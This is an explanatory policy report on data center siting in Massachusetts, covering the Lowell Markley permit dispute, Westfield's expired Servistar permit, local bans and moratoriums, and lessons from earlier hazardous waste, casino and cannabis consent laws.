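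Fortes recorded noise levels for a year and said they regularly exceeded state limits. A noise expert supported the readings, but MassDEP's appeals officer excluded both witnesses' testimony because neither had shown expertise in Massachusetts air permitting. A separate group of residents filed a proposed class action over the noise on May 27, 2026, according to ClassAction.org's *Markley Lowell Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over ‘Noise Pollution’* (2026).

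Most of the evidence on exhaust concerns what the permit allows. The 27 generators may emit up to 42.92 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which can trigger asthma. At 50 tons, the site would count as a major source of pollution and face a more extensive review. To stay below that level, Markley agreed to run each generator for no more than 70 hours a year, down from 100. At 100 hours, the generators could emit about 61 tons.

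Actual emissions could be much lower. Five minutes a week is just over four hours a year, or 6 percent of the limit. But the residents allege that Markley runs the engines outside approved schedules and beyond its permit limits. One plaintiff with asthma, who lives 400 feet from the fence, said she had used her inhaler every day since the 2025 expansion, compared with about once every five months before. Her account doesn't prove that the generators are the cause. The neighborhood already has more nitrogen dioxide than 94 percent of the state's comparable areas, which makes it harder to identify one source but any addition more worrying.

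The complaint about electric bills, which Howard raised in the Senate, is the weakest. National Grid, the local utility, upgraded 199 poles to carry more power to the data center. But it charges the same delivery rates across its Massachusetts territory, so any cost it passed on would be shared by far more customers than the data center's neighbors.

### The case against the air permit

Residents appealed the air permit within MassDEP in July 2025, the month it was issued. They argued that the department should have studied the generators' effects together with the area's existing pollution, considered alternatives to diesel and dealt with the noise.

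They also claimed that Markley had given the state false or incomplete information that made its emissions look lower than they were. Markley's application in the spring of 2025 described seven generators on the site. Residents counted 21 in June, partly from drone footage. On September 23 a MassDEP engineer counted 22, three more than the department's most recent final approval allowed. The residents also say that Markley's emissions logs omit four generators.

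The department needs an accurate count of the generators already running to judge the effect of adding more. A wrong count alone would not show that the permit's emissions limit is wrong, because that limit covers all 27 generators.

On September 29, six days after the engineer's visit, MassDEP signed an agreement that let Markley install and operate the eight disputed generators while the appeal continued. The residents did not know about the agreement. They noticed construction in January 2026, asked Markley about it and received a copy in February. MassDEP called such agreements common practice. Because the agreement cited no violation, the residents argue that the department used its enforcement powers to avoid its own appeal process.

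The department dismissed the appeal without a hearing on the evidence. It ruled that seven of the eight remaining residents had failed to file sworn statements showing their right to appeal. It also ruled that the eighth, Fortes, could not raise five of the claims because he had left them out of his written comments on the draft permit. MassDEP's *Final Decision on Reconsideration* (2026), which Commissioner Bonnie Heiple signed on July 10, upheld those rulings.

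Heiple also rejected the argument for a cumulative impact analysis. She found no clear error in treating the data center as exempt, because it was an existing facility that already had an air approval.

### The August ruling

The residents sued MassDEP and Markley in April 2026, asking the Superior Court to cancel the permit and the September agreement. At a hearing on July 29, they asked the judge to stop all eight generators while the case continued, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Judge Hears Arguments in Challenge to Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026).

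On August 10, Judge C. William Barrett partly granted their request. He blocked the four generators that Markley had not yet installed but let it operate the four it had already installed, under the permit's conditions. That leaves Markley with 23 generators for now.

Barrett found that the residents might win because they had not had a full opportunity to be heard, according to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*. InsideLowell's *Court Rules Against Markley and DEP on Backup Generators* (2026) quotes his finding that the potential harms to residents "far outweigh any harm to Markley", which was not using all the backup generators it already had.

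The ruling is temporary and does not decide whether the generators are unsafe or whether Markley understated its emissions. Even if the residents win, the court might do no more than send the permit back to MassDEP for a proper hearing. Markley's chief executive, Jeff Markley, said the judge had seen "a limited set of facts and arguments" and predicted the company would win. Reporters who visited Castle in October could still hear construction behind the fence. The court does not appear to have issued a final ruling by early December.

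### What the city's moratorium stops

Lowell's council voted 10-0 in March 2026 to halt data center construction for 360 days. Union electricians opposed the pause, while neighbors supported it. Council member Rita Mercier asked, "Do I like the neighbors or do I like the union?" She praised Markley's improvements to the property before voting for the pause.

The moratorium covers expansions of existing data centers as well as new ones, according to InsideLowell's *Markley Group Launches Campaign to Reconsider Moratorium* (2026). But after Markley sued, the city agreed to let the company proceed with expansion plans that predate the moratorium. The moratorium therefore stops new plans at the site but not the growth that led residents to ask for it. The council's vote did not block the four generators, so the neighbors still needed the court to do so.

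Markley has since started a petition asking the council to reconsider. The company says people confuse its site, where hospitals, banks and universities rent space, with the much larger campuses that have caused disputes elsewhere.

The pause could still have a lasting effect, because it gives the city time to rewrite its zoning and perhaps require community benefits agreements itself. A local rule could cover expansions too small to fall under Healey's order.

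### Whether the order would have applied

Markley has not published how much peak demand each expansion added, which is the figure the order compares with 25 megawatts. The capacity of its backup generators gives a rough upper limit, because a data center normally installs more than enough to cover its full load. The generators that MassDEP approved in November 2023 and July 2025 can each produce three megawatts.

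| Date | Project | Backup capacity added | Would the order have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | New data center with a planned 50 megawatts | Seven generators | Probably |
| 2018 | New building of 65,000 square feet | Unknown | Probably not |
| November 2023 | Four generators | 12 megawatts | No |
| March 2025 | Eight generators | 24 megawatts, if they are the same size | Probably not |
| July 2025 | Eight generators | 24 megawatts | Almost certainly not |

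The 2018 building would add about nine megawatts if it used as much power per square foot as Markley planned for the original site.

The July 2025 expansion, now in court, would fall one megawatt short of the threshold even if every new generator ran at full power to meet new demand. The added demand is probably well below that, since Markley keeps spare engines in case others fail. If the court sends the permit back, MassDEP could therefore approve the same eight generators again without a benefits agreement.

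Combining the expansions could change the result. The three approvals since 2023 cover 20 generators, or 60 megawatts if all are the same size. Even if new demand were only half that, it would be 30 megawatts. MassDEP would have had a reasonable case for combining at least the last two expansions, because Markley applied for the third the month after it received approval for the second. But the order has no clear rule for combining phases, and the department treated each application separately.

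### Whether earlier safeguards would have helped

Adam Reynolds, a lawyer at the Conservation Law Foundation, said that if safeguards like the order's had been in place earlier, "the community could have had a very different experience." They would have had the best chance of making a difference in 2015, when Markley planned a data center twice as large as the order's threshold.

Giving Lowell a veto probably would not have stopped the project. The factory had stood empty for almost two decades, and the city council, which approved the tax breaks unanimously, would presumably have signed a benefits agreement too. The state might also have had no air permit to withhold, because Markley installed its first seven generators under a program that lets owners certify that they meet the state's standards instead of applying for approval.

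The order could still have helped by improving the terms. A good agreement in 2015 might have capped the number of generators, set a noise limit at the property line, required the neighbors' consent for any expansion, however small, and set a penalty for breaking the local hiring promise. But the city would have had to think of those terms when the site had seven generators and few people expected the AI boom. A weak agreement would have left the neighbors about where they are now.

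The order's ban on non-disclosure agreements would not have exposed the September 2025 deal either. MassDEP and Markley did not need such an agreement to keep the deal secret, because nobody told residents about it.

The foundation's other criticism, that the order does nothing about existing harms, is largely correct. The order doesn't require Markley to quiet its cooling equipment, replace diesel engines or move them away from homes. Annual reports from operating data centers could eventually show how much power the site uses and how often its generators run, if the state requests those figures in its guidance and includes older sites.

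Healey's administration could do more in Lowell without changing the order. MassDEP could measure the noise itself, check the generator logs, and agree to study the neighborhood's combined pollution before allowing the last four engines. Through August, MassDEP was instead defending the permit in court.

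## Westfield, Holyoke and other places that used their own zoning powers

Lowell's council paused data centers a decade after Markley arrived, but other Massachusetts communities have had to decide before a large commercial data center opened. In 2021 Westfield approved a campus at least ten times the size of Markley's Boston site, and five years later construction had not started. In 2026 at least six cities and towns besides Lowell, including Westfield, banned or paused data centers using zoning powers they had long before Healey's order.

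### What Westfield approved

Servistar Realties, a company with three equal partners from Connecticut's energy industry, approached Westfield in May 2021. It wanted to put up ten buildings with 2.7 million square feet of space on about 155 acres beside the city's airport and above an aquifer. Comparisons in The Shoestring's *AI Hallucination?* imply that the project would need roughly 300 to 425 megawatts of electricity, while the whole city's demand peaks at 85. GBH reported cost estimates of $2.5 billion to $4 billion.

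The zoning required a special permit, so the city could have refused. The Westfield News reported that the planning board unanimously approved the permit and the site plan on October 19, 2021, after more than an hour of questions about fire protection, the diesel generators and other matters.

Servistar also requested a tax agreement under Chapter 121A, a state law that lets a city accept negotiated payments instead of property tax on "blighted" land (Westfield Planning Board, 2021). Servistar argued that the site qualified because of its wet, loose soil and the high-voltage lines that crossed it, although the campus needed those lines for power. The city council conditionally approved the deal in October 2021, with three members opposed.

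Servistar would pay $352 million over 40 years, an average of $8.8 million a year, and would owe no tax on its computer hardware. Chesto (2024) reported a total of up to $372 million in *A multibillion-dollar data center project is coming to Western Mass*, citing Jeff Daley, whose development agency advised the project. The lower figure is probably right, because The Shoestring published it as a correction. Chesto also reported that Servistar negotiated below-market electricity rates with the city-owned utility, Westfield Gas & Electric.

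Dave Flaherty, a councilor who voted no, told The Shoestring that the developers presented the tax deal as "take it or leave it", but state officials had confirmed to him that the council could negotiate. He thinks Westfield and many other communities lack the "expertise or gumption" to bargain with developers. The council did not get a deadline for starting construction, whereas Boston, under the same law, reserves the right to rescind its approval if a developer has not started within a year.

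### Why nobody built it

In 2021 Servistar hoped to break ground in 2023, according to O'Brien (2021). In November 2024, after the Legislature passed the sales tax exemption, Daley expected construction to start in early 2026. In August 2025 he said construction would likely start within 12 months, once the company found a tenant.

Public records contradicted this optimism. In December 2025 The Shoestring reported that the project appeared to be abandoned:

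- The post office had returned the city's mailed copy of the special permit as "refused", and the city had heard nothing from the developers since.
- Servistar had withdrawn from a study of the grid improvements the site needed in February 2022. Starting again would take at least two years.
- It had never filed for the state environmental review.
- The state had dissolved the company at the end of 2024 because it had not filed annual reports for two years.

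John Fonfara, a Connecticut state senator and one of the three partners, said in March 2025 that the project had been dead for two years for lack of financing. Daley had meanwhile been telling reporters that several potential tenants were interested. Both could be true, since a company can be interested without committing money.

The cost of electricity was a larger obstacle than local taxes. Servistar's chief executive, Erik Bartone, told BusinessWest (2021) that electricity typically makes up 50 to 60 percent of a data center's operating costs, and property tax 10 to 15 percent. Westfield could cut the tax, and its utility could offer a discount on electricity, but neither could change the price of power across New England.

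Adam Winstanley, a commercial developer who has worked for Amazon, considered another Westfield site in 2024 and gave up. He told The Shoestring that operators want power at 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far below New England's prices, and that the grid could not supply enough. "It'll never happen in New England," he said. The Kraft Group is nonetheless pursuing a campus in Sutton, which is also still only a proposal.

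### How Westfield changed its answer

Servistar reappeared in 2026. Its representatives met Mayor Michael McCabe to discuss power, water and environmental concerns, according to BusinessWest's *Exercise Caution with Data Centers*, an editorial that supported moratoriums. In June the mayor's office said the project was progressing. Servistar said it would not connect directly to the city utility's distribution system and so would not raise other customers' costs.

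By then many residents had turned against it. On July 6 the city council unanimously gave final approval to a 365-day moratorium, according to The Reminder's *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium* (2026). One speaker said the room had not been as full in 2021. Opinion also shifted nationally. In a Pew survey cited in Sunil's *Massachusetts town residents push back against Kraft's proposed $16 billion data center* (2026), 54 percent of Americans said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

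Officials did not expect the moratorium to affect Servistar, which already had its permit, but that permit was about to run out. Under Westfield's zoning ordinance, a special permit lapses if construction has not begun within three years, unless the board makes an exception "for good cause". A state extension had added two years, moving Servistar's deadline to October 2026.

About a hundred tradesmen rallied for the Westfield data center on September 15, outnumbering opponents, according to Paleologopoulos (2026), in *As Westfield data center permit vote looms*. In mid-October the planning board still voted unanimously against a three-year extension of the special permit, citing a lack of good cause, according to Porter (2026), in *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Westfield Planning Board denies permit extension for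 hyperscale data center project* that the campus has "no path forward" without the extension.

Servistar filed an appeal on November 4 in the Land Court, a state court that hears property disputes. Its complaint names the planning board's members as defendants, according to *Servistar files Land Court appeal of denial of permit extension* (Porter, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

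If Servistar loses, it will have to start again under harder conditions. The moratorium runs until July 2027, and the council wants new zoning rules by then. The company would also need a community benefits agreement under Healey's order. The planning board stopped the project without the order, by enforcing a deadline in the city's own zoning code.

### Bans, near-bans and pauses elsewhere

Most of the other communities that acted in 2026 are in western Massachusetts. According to *Northampton data center moratorium* (Cammalleri, 2026), by November Greenfield and Easthampton had moratoriums, and Holyoke and Shutesbury had bans.

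| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Near-ban that allows only far smaller data centers | Adopted in late April 2026 |
| Shutesbury | Ban | Town vote scheduled for May 9, 2026; in place by November |
| Holyoke | Ban, with an exemption for an academic computing center | In force by July 2026 |
| Westfield | 365-day moratorium | Adopted unanimously on July 6, 2026 |
| Greenfield and Easthampton | Moratoriums | Adopted by November 2026 |
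| Northampton | One-year moratorium on commercial data centers | Planning board and a council committee unanimously in favor by November 2; full council due to vote a week later |
| Everett | Citywide ban | Proposed; planning board hearing scheduled for April 2026 |
| New Bedford | Citywide ban | Proposed by the mayor in September 2026 |
| Salem | Citywide ban | Proposed by the mayor in July 2026 |

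Holyoke acted after a developer proposed a $200 million data center in the former Hampden Paper complex. The council first considered a moratorium but then passed a ban, apparently the first outright one in the state, according to WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (2026). The ban may not be permanent, since council vice president Meg Magrath-Smith said the idea was to "put the ban forward", study the subject and then perhaps write an ordinance like Mansfield's. She said some data centers might suit Holyoke, but the council couldn't yet tell which.

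Shutesbury's measure may have changed. Before the vote, *Can Massachusetts Avoid Data Center Distress Seen In Other States?*, published by the Boston nonprofit news organization BINJ, described it as a moratorium similar to Lowell's.

Everett's dispute is over the former ExxonMobil site, a large redevelopment area near Boston. Stephanie McColaugh, a planning board member, proposed the ban after noticing data centers among the site's possible uses. The developer, the Davis Companies, told WBUR that it had no specific plans for one but didn't want the city to "put a sign out that says, 'Closed for business.'" McColaugh said she could accept a data center that did no environmental damage and paid for its infrastructure, so a special permit requirement might satisfy both her and the developer.

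New Bedford's proposed ban would work much like a moratorium without an end date. Mayor Jon Mitchell wanted it to take effect immediately so that planners could write an approval process, according to The New Bedford Light. He mentioned no active proposal in his letter to the council, and the city's development director had already said that New Bedford had no site large enough. The ban would therefore have little effect unless someone proposed a smaller data center or the technology came to need less land.

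On September 16, Salem's zoning board rejected a developer's appeal over a permit the city had revoked, according to *Salem zoning board rejects developer's plan for data center* (Adame, 2026).

Some towns moved more slowly. Athol's planning board unanimously sent a draft moratorium to the town's lawyer in August, according to Athol Daily News' *Athol Planning Board advances data center moratorium* (2026). South Hadley's officials evidently did not assume that Healey's order made local rules unnecessary. They began work on a moratorium or ban after she signed it, but the effort stalled in October while they weighed the effects on utilities and the tax base, according to Klein's *South Hadley holds off on data center moratorium* (2026).

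### What zoning law lets a community do

Massachusetts gives cities and towns wide control over land use, within limits set by the state Zoning Act and court decisions. Changing a zoning code normally takes a public hearing and a two-thirds vote of the city council or town meeting, the assembly of voters that acts as a town's legislature.

A local board can attach reasonable conditions to the site plan of a project that zoning allows by right, but it can rarely refuse the plan. A developer who fails to get a special permit can appeal under Section 17 of the Zoning Act. A solar company did so after the town of Northfield turned it down, and the case led to the Massachusetts Land Court's *Decision on Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In such appeals, the judge hears the evidence afresh but overturns a board only if its decision was arbitrary or based on a legal error.

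That standard makes Servistar's case difficult. Servistar can cite its meetings with the mayor and its spending, which one resident put at almost $700,000, but the board can point to years in which the company did not file for state review or rejoin the grid study. A judge might find some merit in Servistar's argument and still uphold the board's decision.

**Banning a use.** The Zoning Act gave the solar company an advantage because it restricts local rules on certain uses, including solar energy, religion and nonprofit education. Commercial data centers are not among those uses, so a community generally needs only a rational public reason to exclude them, such as noise or strain on the water supply.

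The protection for education may help explain why Holyoke exempted the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, since the universities behind it might have had a good claim against a ban that covered it.

A town must send a new by-law to the Attorney General, who has 90 days to decide whether it conflicts with state law or the constitution. The Attorney General does not judge whether the policy is wise. If the office does nothing in that time, the by-law takes effect. City ordinances do not go through this review, so it applied to Mansfield's and Shutesbury's measures but not to Holyoke's and Westfield's.

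It is unclear whether the Attorney General has issued a decision on a data center by-law. The closest guide is two 2013 decisions on medical marijuana. The office rejected Wakefield's ban on dispensaries because it conflicted with a state law meant to make them available across Massachusetts, but approved a temporary moratorium in Burlington. No state law requires towns to accept data centers, and the sales tax exemption encourages companies to build them but doesn't give any company a right to a site. A data center ban should therefore have a better chance of approval than Wakefield's did.

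A moratorium must be temporary and serve a planning purpose. In *Collura v. Arlington* (1975), the state's highest court upheld a two-year halt on new apartment buildings in parts of a town while it prepared a plan. In *Zuckerman v. Hadley* (2004), the same court struck down a limit on the pace of home building that had no end date. The one-year data center moratoriums look safe if officials use the time to write rules. Repeated extensions without progress would be easier to challenge.

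A developer can sometimes keep the old zoning by filing a plan before a change takes effect. If the plan subdivides the land and the planning board later approves it, the old zoning governs that land for eight years. A simpler plan, which divides land along existing roads, protects the permitted uses for three years. A moratorium aimed at a particular project can therefore come too late to stop it.

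A building permit or special permit also stays valid after a zoning change if the city issued it before giving notice of the hearing on that change and the holder starts work within 12 months. Servistar had not started after nearly five years, so Westfield might have been able to apply its moratorium to the campus after all, unless the state's permit extension also lengthened the 12-month period.

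Law360's *AI Land Use Fights Are Just Getting Started In Mass* described cities and towns as scrambling to update their zoning, with court disputes likely to follow.

### What the order adds to zoning

The order helps a community most where its zoning code gives it the least control.

| Situation | What the community can do with zoning | What the order adds for a project above 25 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
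| The code allows data centers by right | Attach conditions, or change the code in time | A new way to stop the project, if it needs a state permit |
| A filed plan protects the site from new zoning | Apply the old rules only | A way to stop or delay a project that the new zoning cannot reach |
| The code requires a special permit | Refuse the permit | More bargaining power, and a second barrier if a court overturns the refusal |
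| A ban or moratorium applies | Refuse the project | Nothing until the ban or moratorium ends |
| The site is in the next town | Object | A possible claim to consultation and benefits |

New Bedford is in the first situation. If it had a suitable site, a company that met the existing code would still need a benefits agreement before MassDEP approved its generators. The requirement would help the city, but only if the state enforced it in the kind of case a developer would be most likely to win in court.

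Filed plans could matter in Sutton, where residents have raised the possibility of a moratorium. The Kraft Group's proposed data center would begin with two buildings of about 90 megawatts each, opening in 2029, according to Sunil. Some members of the Select Board said they felt pressured to decide before the annual town meeting in May. The town says it is giving the project "good-faith consideration" (CBS News, *Mega data center proposed by Kraft Group getting "good-faith consideration"*, 2026).

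If Sutton's zoning already allows the campus, the company could file a subdivision plan before voters adopt a moratorium and remain under the current zoning for years. That protection covers only local zoning, so state agencies could still withhold permits under the order. This would give the town some bargaining power even though the moratorium would not apply to the project. If the zoning does not allow the campus, the company needs a two-thirds vote of town meeting to change it, so just over a third of the voters present could stop the project without the order.

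Westfield already had the power to refuse in 2021 because its planning board controlled the special permit, but the city was unwilling to bargain. The order could have helped by requiring a benefits agreement and having a state office check it. Flaherty and the other two opponents on the council could then have argued that the state would not accept "take it or leave it." The state's standards also recommend deadlines and penalties, but these apply to the promised benefits and would not necessarily have forced Servistar to start building.

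Consent and a better contract would not have fixed the project's financing and might have made it harder, because the company would have had to pay for benefits and new clean electricity on top of an expensive power supply.

Holyoke's ban covers projects that are too small for the order. If the $200 million Hampden Paper project cost as much per megawatt as the Sutton campus, nearly $18 million, it would draw only about 11 megawatts, less than half the order's threshold. This estimate is rough because costs vary with the building and its equipment. A small data center in an old mill can still trouble its neighbors, and only local rules would let the city refuse it.

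At Westfield's July meeting, Rachelle Randall of neighboring Southwick asked the council to consider how a data center would affect nearby towns, especially their utility costs. She said Southwick had passed a moratorium. The moratorium would not have stopped a data center in Westfield, because Southwick's voters have no say over zoning there. Under the order, they could at least ask the developer to consult them and ask the state to reject an agreement that left them out.

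## Four earlier Massachusetts laws on local consent

Holyoke and Westfield used zoning powers that cover almost any building. The Massachusetts Legislature wrote special rules on whether a community has to agree to four kinds of project that neighbors often oppose: hazardous waste plants, casinos, cannabis businesses and clean energy facilities. The casino and cannabis laws gave communities a veto. The hazardous waste law required an agreement but let arbitrators impose one, and the clean energy law let a state board make the final decision on large projects. Healey's order is too new to have results, so these laws are the best local evidence of how such rules work.

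### Hazardous waste: an agreement that arbitrators could impose

Around 1980 Massachusetts had almost nowhere to treat its hazardous waste. In 1979 three communities persuaded the Legislature to keep treatment plants out. Yet O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983), in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, reported that only a tiny minority of residents there objected to processing the waste safely in a proper plant, and that most wanted the plants to be somewhere else.

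The three researchers thought the neighbors were behaving rationally, because a treatment plant benefits the whole state while the people beside it bear the risk. The neighbors might accept the plant if the developer shared enough of the benefit with them. The National Academies later called this approach "bartered consent".

All three had a hand in the law that put the idea into practice, the Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act of 1980. Michael O'Hare was a state environmental official while the Legislature was working on it, Debra Sanderson directed the staff of the commission that drafted it, and Lawrence Bacow, later the president of Harvard, joined the state council that ran the process. It worked like this:

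1. A developer told the council what it wanted to build. The council had 15 days to decide whether the proposal was "feasible and deserving of state assistance".
2. Each possible host community had 30 days to set up a local assessment committee, which could include people from neighboring towns. If local officials didn't appoint one, the council would, according to the Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council's *990 CMR* (1993).
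3. The committee could apply for state grants to pay for technical help.
4. The committee and the developer negotiated a siting agreement.
5. If the talks were deadlocked 60 days after the state accepted a preliminary impact report, the council could send the dispute to binding arbitration.

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 12*, nobody could build or run a plant without a siting agreement. The parties could negotiate almost anything, including the plant's design, safety monitoring, early tax payments, cash for the town and compensation for neighbors. Under the Legislature's *Section 13*, the mayor or another chief executive could sign the agreement only after a majority of the committee voted for it.

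After a refusal to sign, the developer and the committee each chose one arbitrator and together chose a third. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 15* gave the panel 45 days to settle the disputed terms, though the council could extend the deadline. The law also allowed a plant with its licenses and a siting agreement to be built on any industrial land by right, and it barred a town from rezoning a site once a developer had named it.

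### Warren and the other refusals

Warren, a small town in central Massachusetts, soon tested the law. In 1981 IT Corporation proposed a plant and narrowed its list of sites to two, both in Warren. In November the town adopted by-laws that would have kept the plant out. It also set up its committee and accepted the state's grants, and it sued in January 1982.

In *Warren v. Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council* (1984), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the law and ruled that the town's by-laws could not exclude the plant. The court rejected Warren's argument that its constitutional right to govern itself in local matters entitled it to a hearing before the council found the proposal feasible. It said the Legislature had offered towns money and "significant control" over siting in return for "denying municipalities the right to veto facilities outright".

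IT Corporation never built the plant. Developers made about six proposals under the law in its first decade, including one from Clean Harbors for an incinerator in Braintree, but none led to a new facility. Michael Wheeler, a negotiation scholar, called the law a failure in the title of a 1994 article, *Negotiating NIMBYs*. The law is still in effect, although the Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 21D* shows that legislators repealed one section in 1996.

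O'Hare and colleagues had predicted how the siting law might fail. They expected some neighbors to believe that no settlement could serve them better than fighting, and they wrote that a community that fought "tooth-and-nail" would probably win. Opponents could use lawsuits, permit hearings, politics and sit-ins regardless of the siting law. The researchers had therefore advised against letting the state simply overrule a town. They saw arbitration as a milder threat that would make a negotiated deal look better than an imposed one. In Massachusetts the threat was too weak, because towns could still reasonably expect to stop a plant after losing an arbitration.

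Kunreuther and Easterling (1996), in *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities*, later concluded that payments can win acceptance for facilities such as landfills and prisons but have serious limits when people consider a project especially risky. For such projects they suggested independent inspections and a local power to shut the facility down, but thought even those might not be enough. Kent Portney, a political scientist who surveyed five Massachusetts communities in the 1980s, also found that offers of compensation changed few opponents' minds about hazardous waste plants.

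Developers had more success with ordinary landfills. Himmelberger and Ratick's *Compensation for Risks* examines the compensation they negotiated with the hosts of 24 solid-waste landfills in Wisconsin.

Hazardous waste plants were hard to build outside Massachusetts too. The law firm Arnold & Porter (1995) found no American example in two decades of a hazardous or radioactive waste site opening on new land and staying open where the local government backed sustained opposition. It added that many other communities had volunteered to host such sites.

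### What hazardous waste suggests about data centers

A data center resembles a landfill more than a hazardous waste plant. Neighbors complain about noise, exhaust and electric bills, which a developer can reduce with quieter fans, cleaner engines or money. Bargaining has the best chance with problems like these. The comparison to a hazardous waste plant is stronger for someone like Eileen Castle in Lowell, who fears that mist from the cooling towers could make her ill. A solar array on the library would not ease that fear, but independent water tests with published results might.

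The two policies also have different aims. Legislators passed the 1980 law to get plants built, so building no new plants counted as failure. Healey wants data centers only on certain terms. If nobody builds a large one, construction unions could be disappointed, while people who wanted a moratorium could consider the policy a success.

O'Hare and colleagues gave advice on three matters that the order leaves open:

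- **Who negotiates.** They preferred the existing local government, with the mayor negotiating and the council ratifying the deal. A city can trade one group's benefits against another's, and it will still exist in 20 years. Most legislators wanted a special committee that guaranteed seats to particular interests, and the law followed that view. The state's data center standards also lean away from city hall, toward community coalitions.
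- **Who pays for expertise.** They wanted the state to give towns money for their own consultants, because neighbors would never treat a developer's report as neutral. Warren received such grants. The order promises towns a guide and answers to their questions.
- **When the state issues permits.** They put final permits after the negotiation, since the deal might change the design. A state agency could meanwhile review the project and issue a draft license. This supports Pierce Atwood's reading of the order, in which a developer can apply for permits before it has an agreement.

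They also argued that a siting law should give communities the formal power to do what they could already do in practice. The order does this in part, since a town that might once have stopped a data center through years of lawsuits can now point to a missing agreement. But towns sometimes win without that formal power, as they did under the 1980 law.

### Casinos: a signed deal, then a vote

To break the hazardous waste deadlock, Resources for the Future's *Protest, Property Rights, and Hazardous Waste* proposed local referendums, on the ground that communities already behaved as if they had a right to refuse. Massachusetts did something similar for casinos in 2011, when it legalized up to three regional resorts and one slots parlor.

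A casino developer had to sign an agreement with the host city or town before asking for a referendum, so people voted on terms they could read. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Host Community Agreements* explains that the agreement had to set out each side's responsibilities and include a community impact fee. The commission's *205 CMR 124.00* requires a favorable vote before the full license application.

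The state commission could still turn down a project after the vote, but it could not approve one that voters had rejected. The commission's chairman, Stephen Crosby, said the Legislature had clearly given local voters veto power, according to NEPR's *Massachusetts Gaming Board Chair Even After Palmer Defeat No Guarantees Springfields Casino* (2013).

Seven places voted on resort casinos in 2013, and four said no.

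| Place | Developer | What it proposed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett, June | Wynn | $30 million before opening, then about $25 million a year | About 86 percent in favor |
| Springfield, July | MGM | An $800 million resort; more than $25 million a year | 58 to 42 percent in favor |
| West Springfield, September | Hard Rock | More than $26 million a year for the city and region, with at least $18 million for the city | 55 to 45 percent against |
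| Palmer, November | Mohegan Sun | A $1 billion resort | Against, by fewer than 100 votes out of about 5,200 |
| East Boston, November | Suffolk Downs | A $1 billion resort at a racetrack | 56 to 44 percent against |
| Revere, November | Suffolk Downs | The same resort, which crossed the city line | In favor |
| Milford, November | Foxwoods | A resort off Interstate 495 | 6,361 to 3,480 against |

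The terms and result for Springfield come from GBH's *Casino Plan Approved* (2013), and those for West Springfield come from WBUR's *West Springfield Voters Reject Casino Proposal* (2013). WBUR's *Mass. Casino Backers Weigh Next Moves After Defeat* (2013) covers the three votes of November 5, and GBH's *Milford Votes Down Foxwoods Casino Proposal* (2013) covers the last vote, in Milford.

Larger payments did not reliably win voters' approval. West Springfield, with about 28,000 people, turned down a minimum payment from Hard Rock worth more than $600 a year per resident. That was almost four times the roughly $165 per resident that MGM offered Springfield, a city of about 153,000. In Milford, opponents warned of traffic and falling property values, and nearly two-thirds of voters sided with them.

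East Boston voters rejected the Suffolk Downs plan in the referendum even though Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, strongly supported it. They had their own vote because the casino law could give the decision to a single ward in the state's largest cities. If the law had required only the mayor's signature, the project would have moved ahead. A mayor and a neighborhood could also disagree over a data center that benefits the whole city but whose generators are heard in one neighborhood.

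Casino resorts in Springfield and Everett and a slots parlor in Plainville had opened by 2019. The Everett resort was a $1.6 billion proposal when Wynn won its license in 2014, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Bay State voters choose to preserve fledgling casino industry*. The local veto therefore sent casinos to places that wanted them but did not keep the industry out of the state.

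### Where the casino comparison breaks down

The casino law is the clearest Massachusetts model of a veto over a single large project, but casino developers had much more money to share with their host communities. The state offered one resort license per region, which protected the winner from nearby competition. MGM's annual payment to Springfield was about 3 percent of the resort's planned cost. At that rate, a $1.8 billion data center of 100 megawatts would pay its host community around $56 million a year. A company that can rent out servers from almost anywhere would leave long before its payments reached that level.

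The voting rule would be easier to apply to data centers. A town could hold an advisory vote on a data center agreement before its officials signed it, and the Environmental Justice Office could treat the result as evidence of consent. A statute would be the safer way to make such a vote binding on state permits.

A casino proposal also tested how local consent works when a site crosses a municipal boundary. Suffolk Downs straddled Boston and Revere, and the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 123.00* treats each municipality on a casino's site as a host. Both East Boston and Revere therefore had to vote yes, according to CBS News' *Suffolk Downs To Reassess Casino Bid After Defeat*. When only Revere did, the developers moved the project entirely into Revere. Revere voters approved the new plan in February 2014, and East Boston could not veto this one, although the casino would have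 been next door. The commission ended the dispute by licensing Wynn's project instead.

The casino law entitled designated "surrounding communities" to their own agreements, with arbitration if talks failed. These communities could win money for traffic or policing, but they couldn't stop the project. The Legislature also set aside at least $50,000 of each application fee to help host and surrounding municipalities study a casino's impact and negotiate. The same arrangement would suit a data center whose nearest homes are in the next town.

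### Cannabis: when a signature is worth money

Massachusetts voters legalized recreational cannabis in 2016. When the Legislature rewrote the law the next year, it required every cannabis business to sign an agreement with its host city or town before getting a state license. A city or town could also ban cannabis businesses, but if its voters had supported legalization, it generally needed a referendum to do so.

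The wording is close to that of Healey's order on data centers, but the cannabis law made the municipality the other party, so a developer could not bypass a mayor or select board by signing with a residents' group.

A community that refused to sign an agreement with a license applicant did not have to reconsider. In *Mederi, Inc. v. Salem* (2021), the state's highest court ruled for Salem, which had declined to sign with one company while choosing others. If a data center developer sued a town for refusing to sign, the town could cite that case.

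The law allowed only modest fees. A community could charge a business an impact fee of up to 3 percent of its gross sales for five years, and the fee had to be reasonably related to the costs the business caused. A shop with $10 million in annual sales would pay at most $300,000 a year, plus a local sales tax.

In practice, many communities charged the full 3 percent without showing any costs, and some also asked for donations. A shop owner who had already leased a building could hardly refuse. The state's Cannabis Control Commission decided it lacked the authority to police the agreements and asked the Legislature for it. One retailer, Stem, sued Haverhill to make the city justify its fee. Northampton, which had one of the state's first two recreational shops, stopped charging impact fees in 2022.

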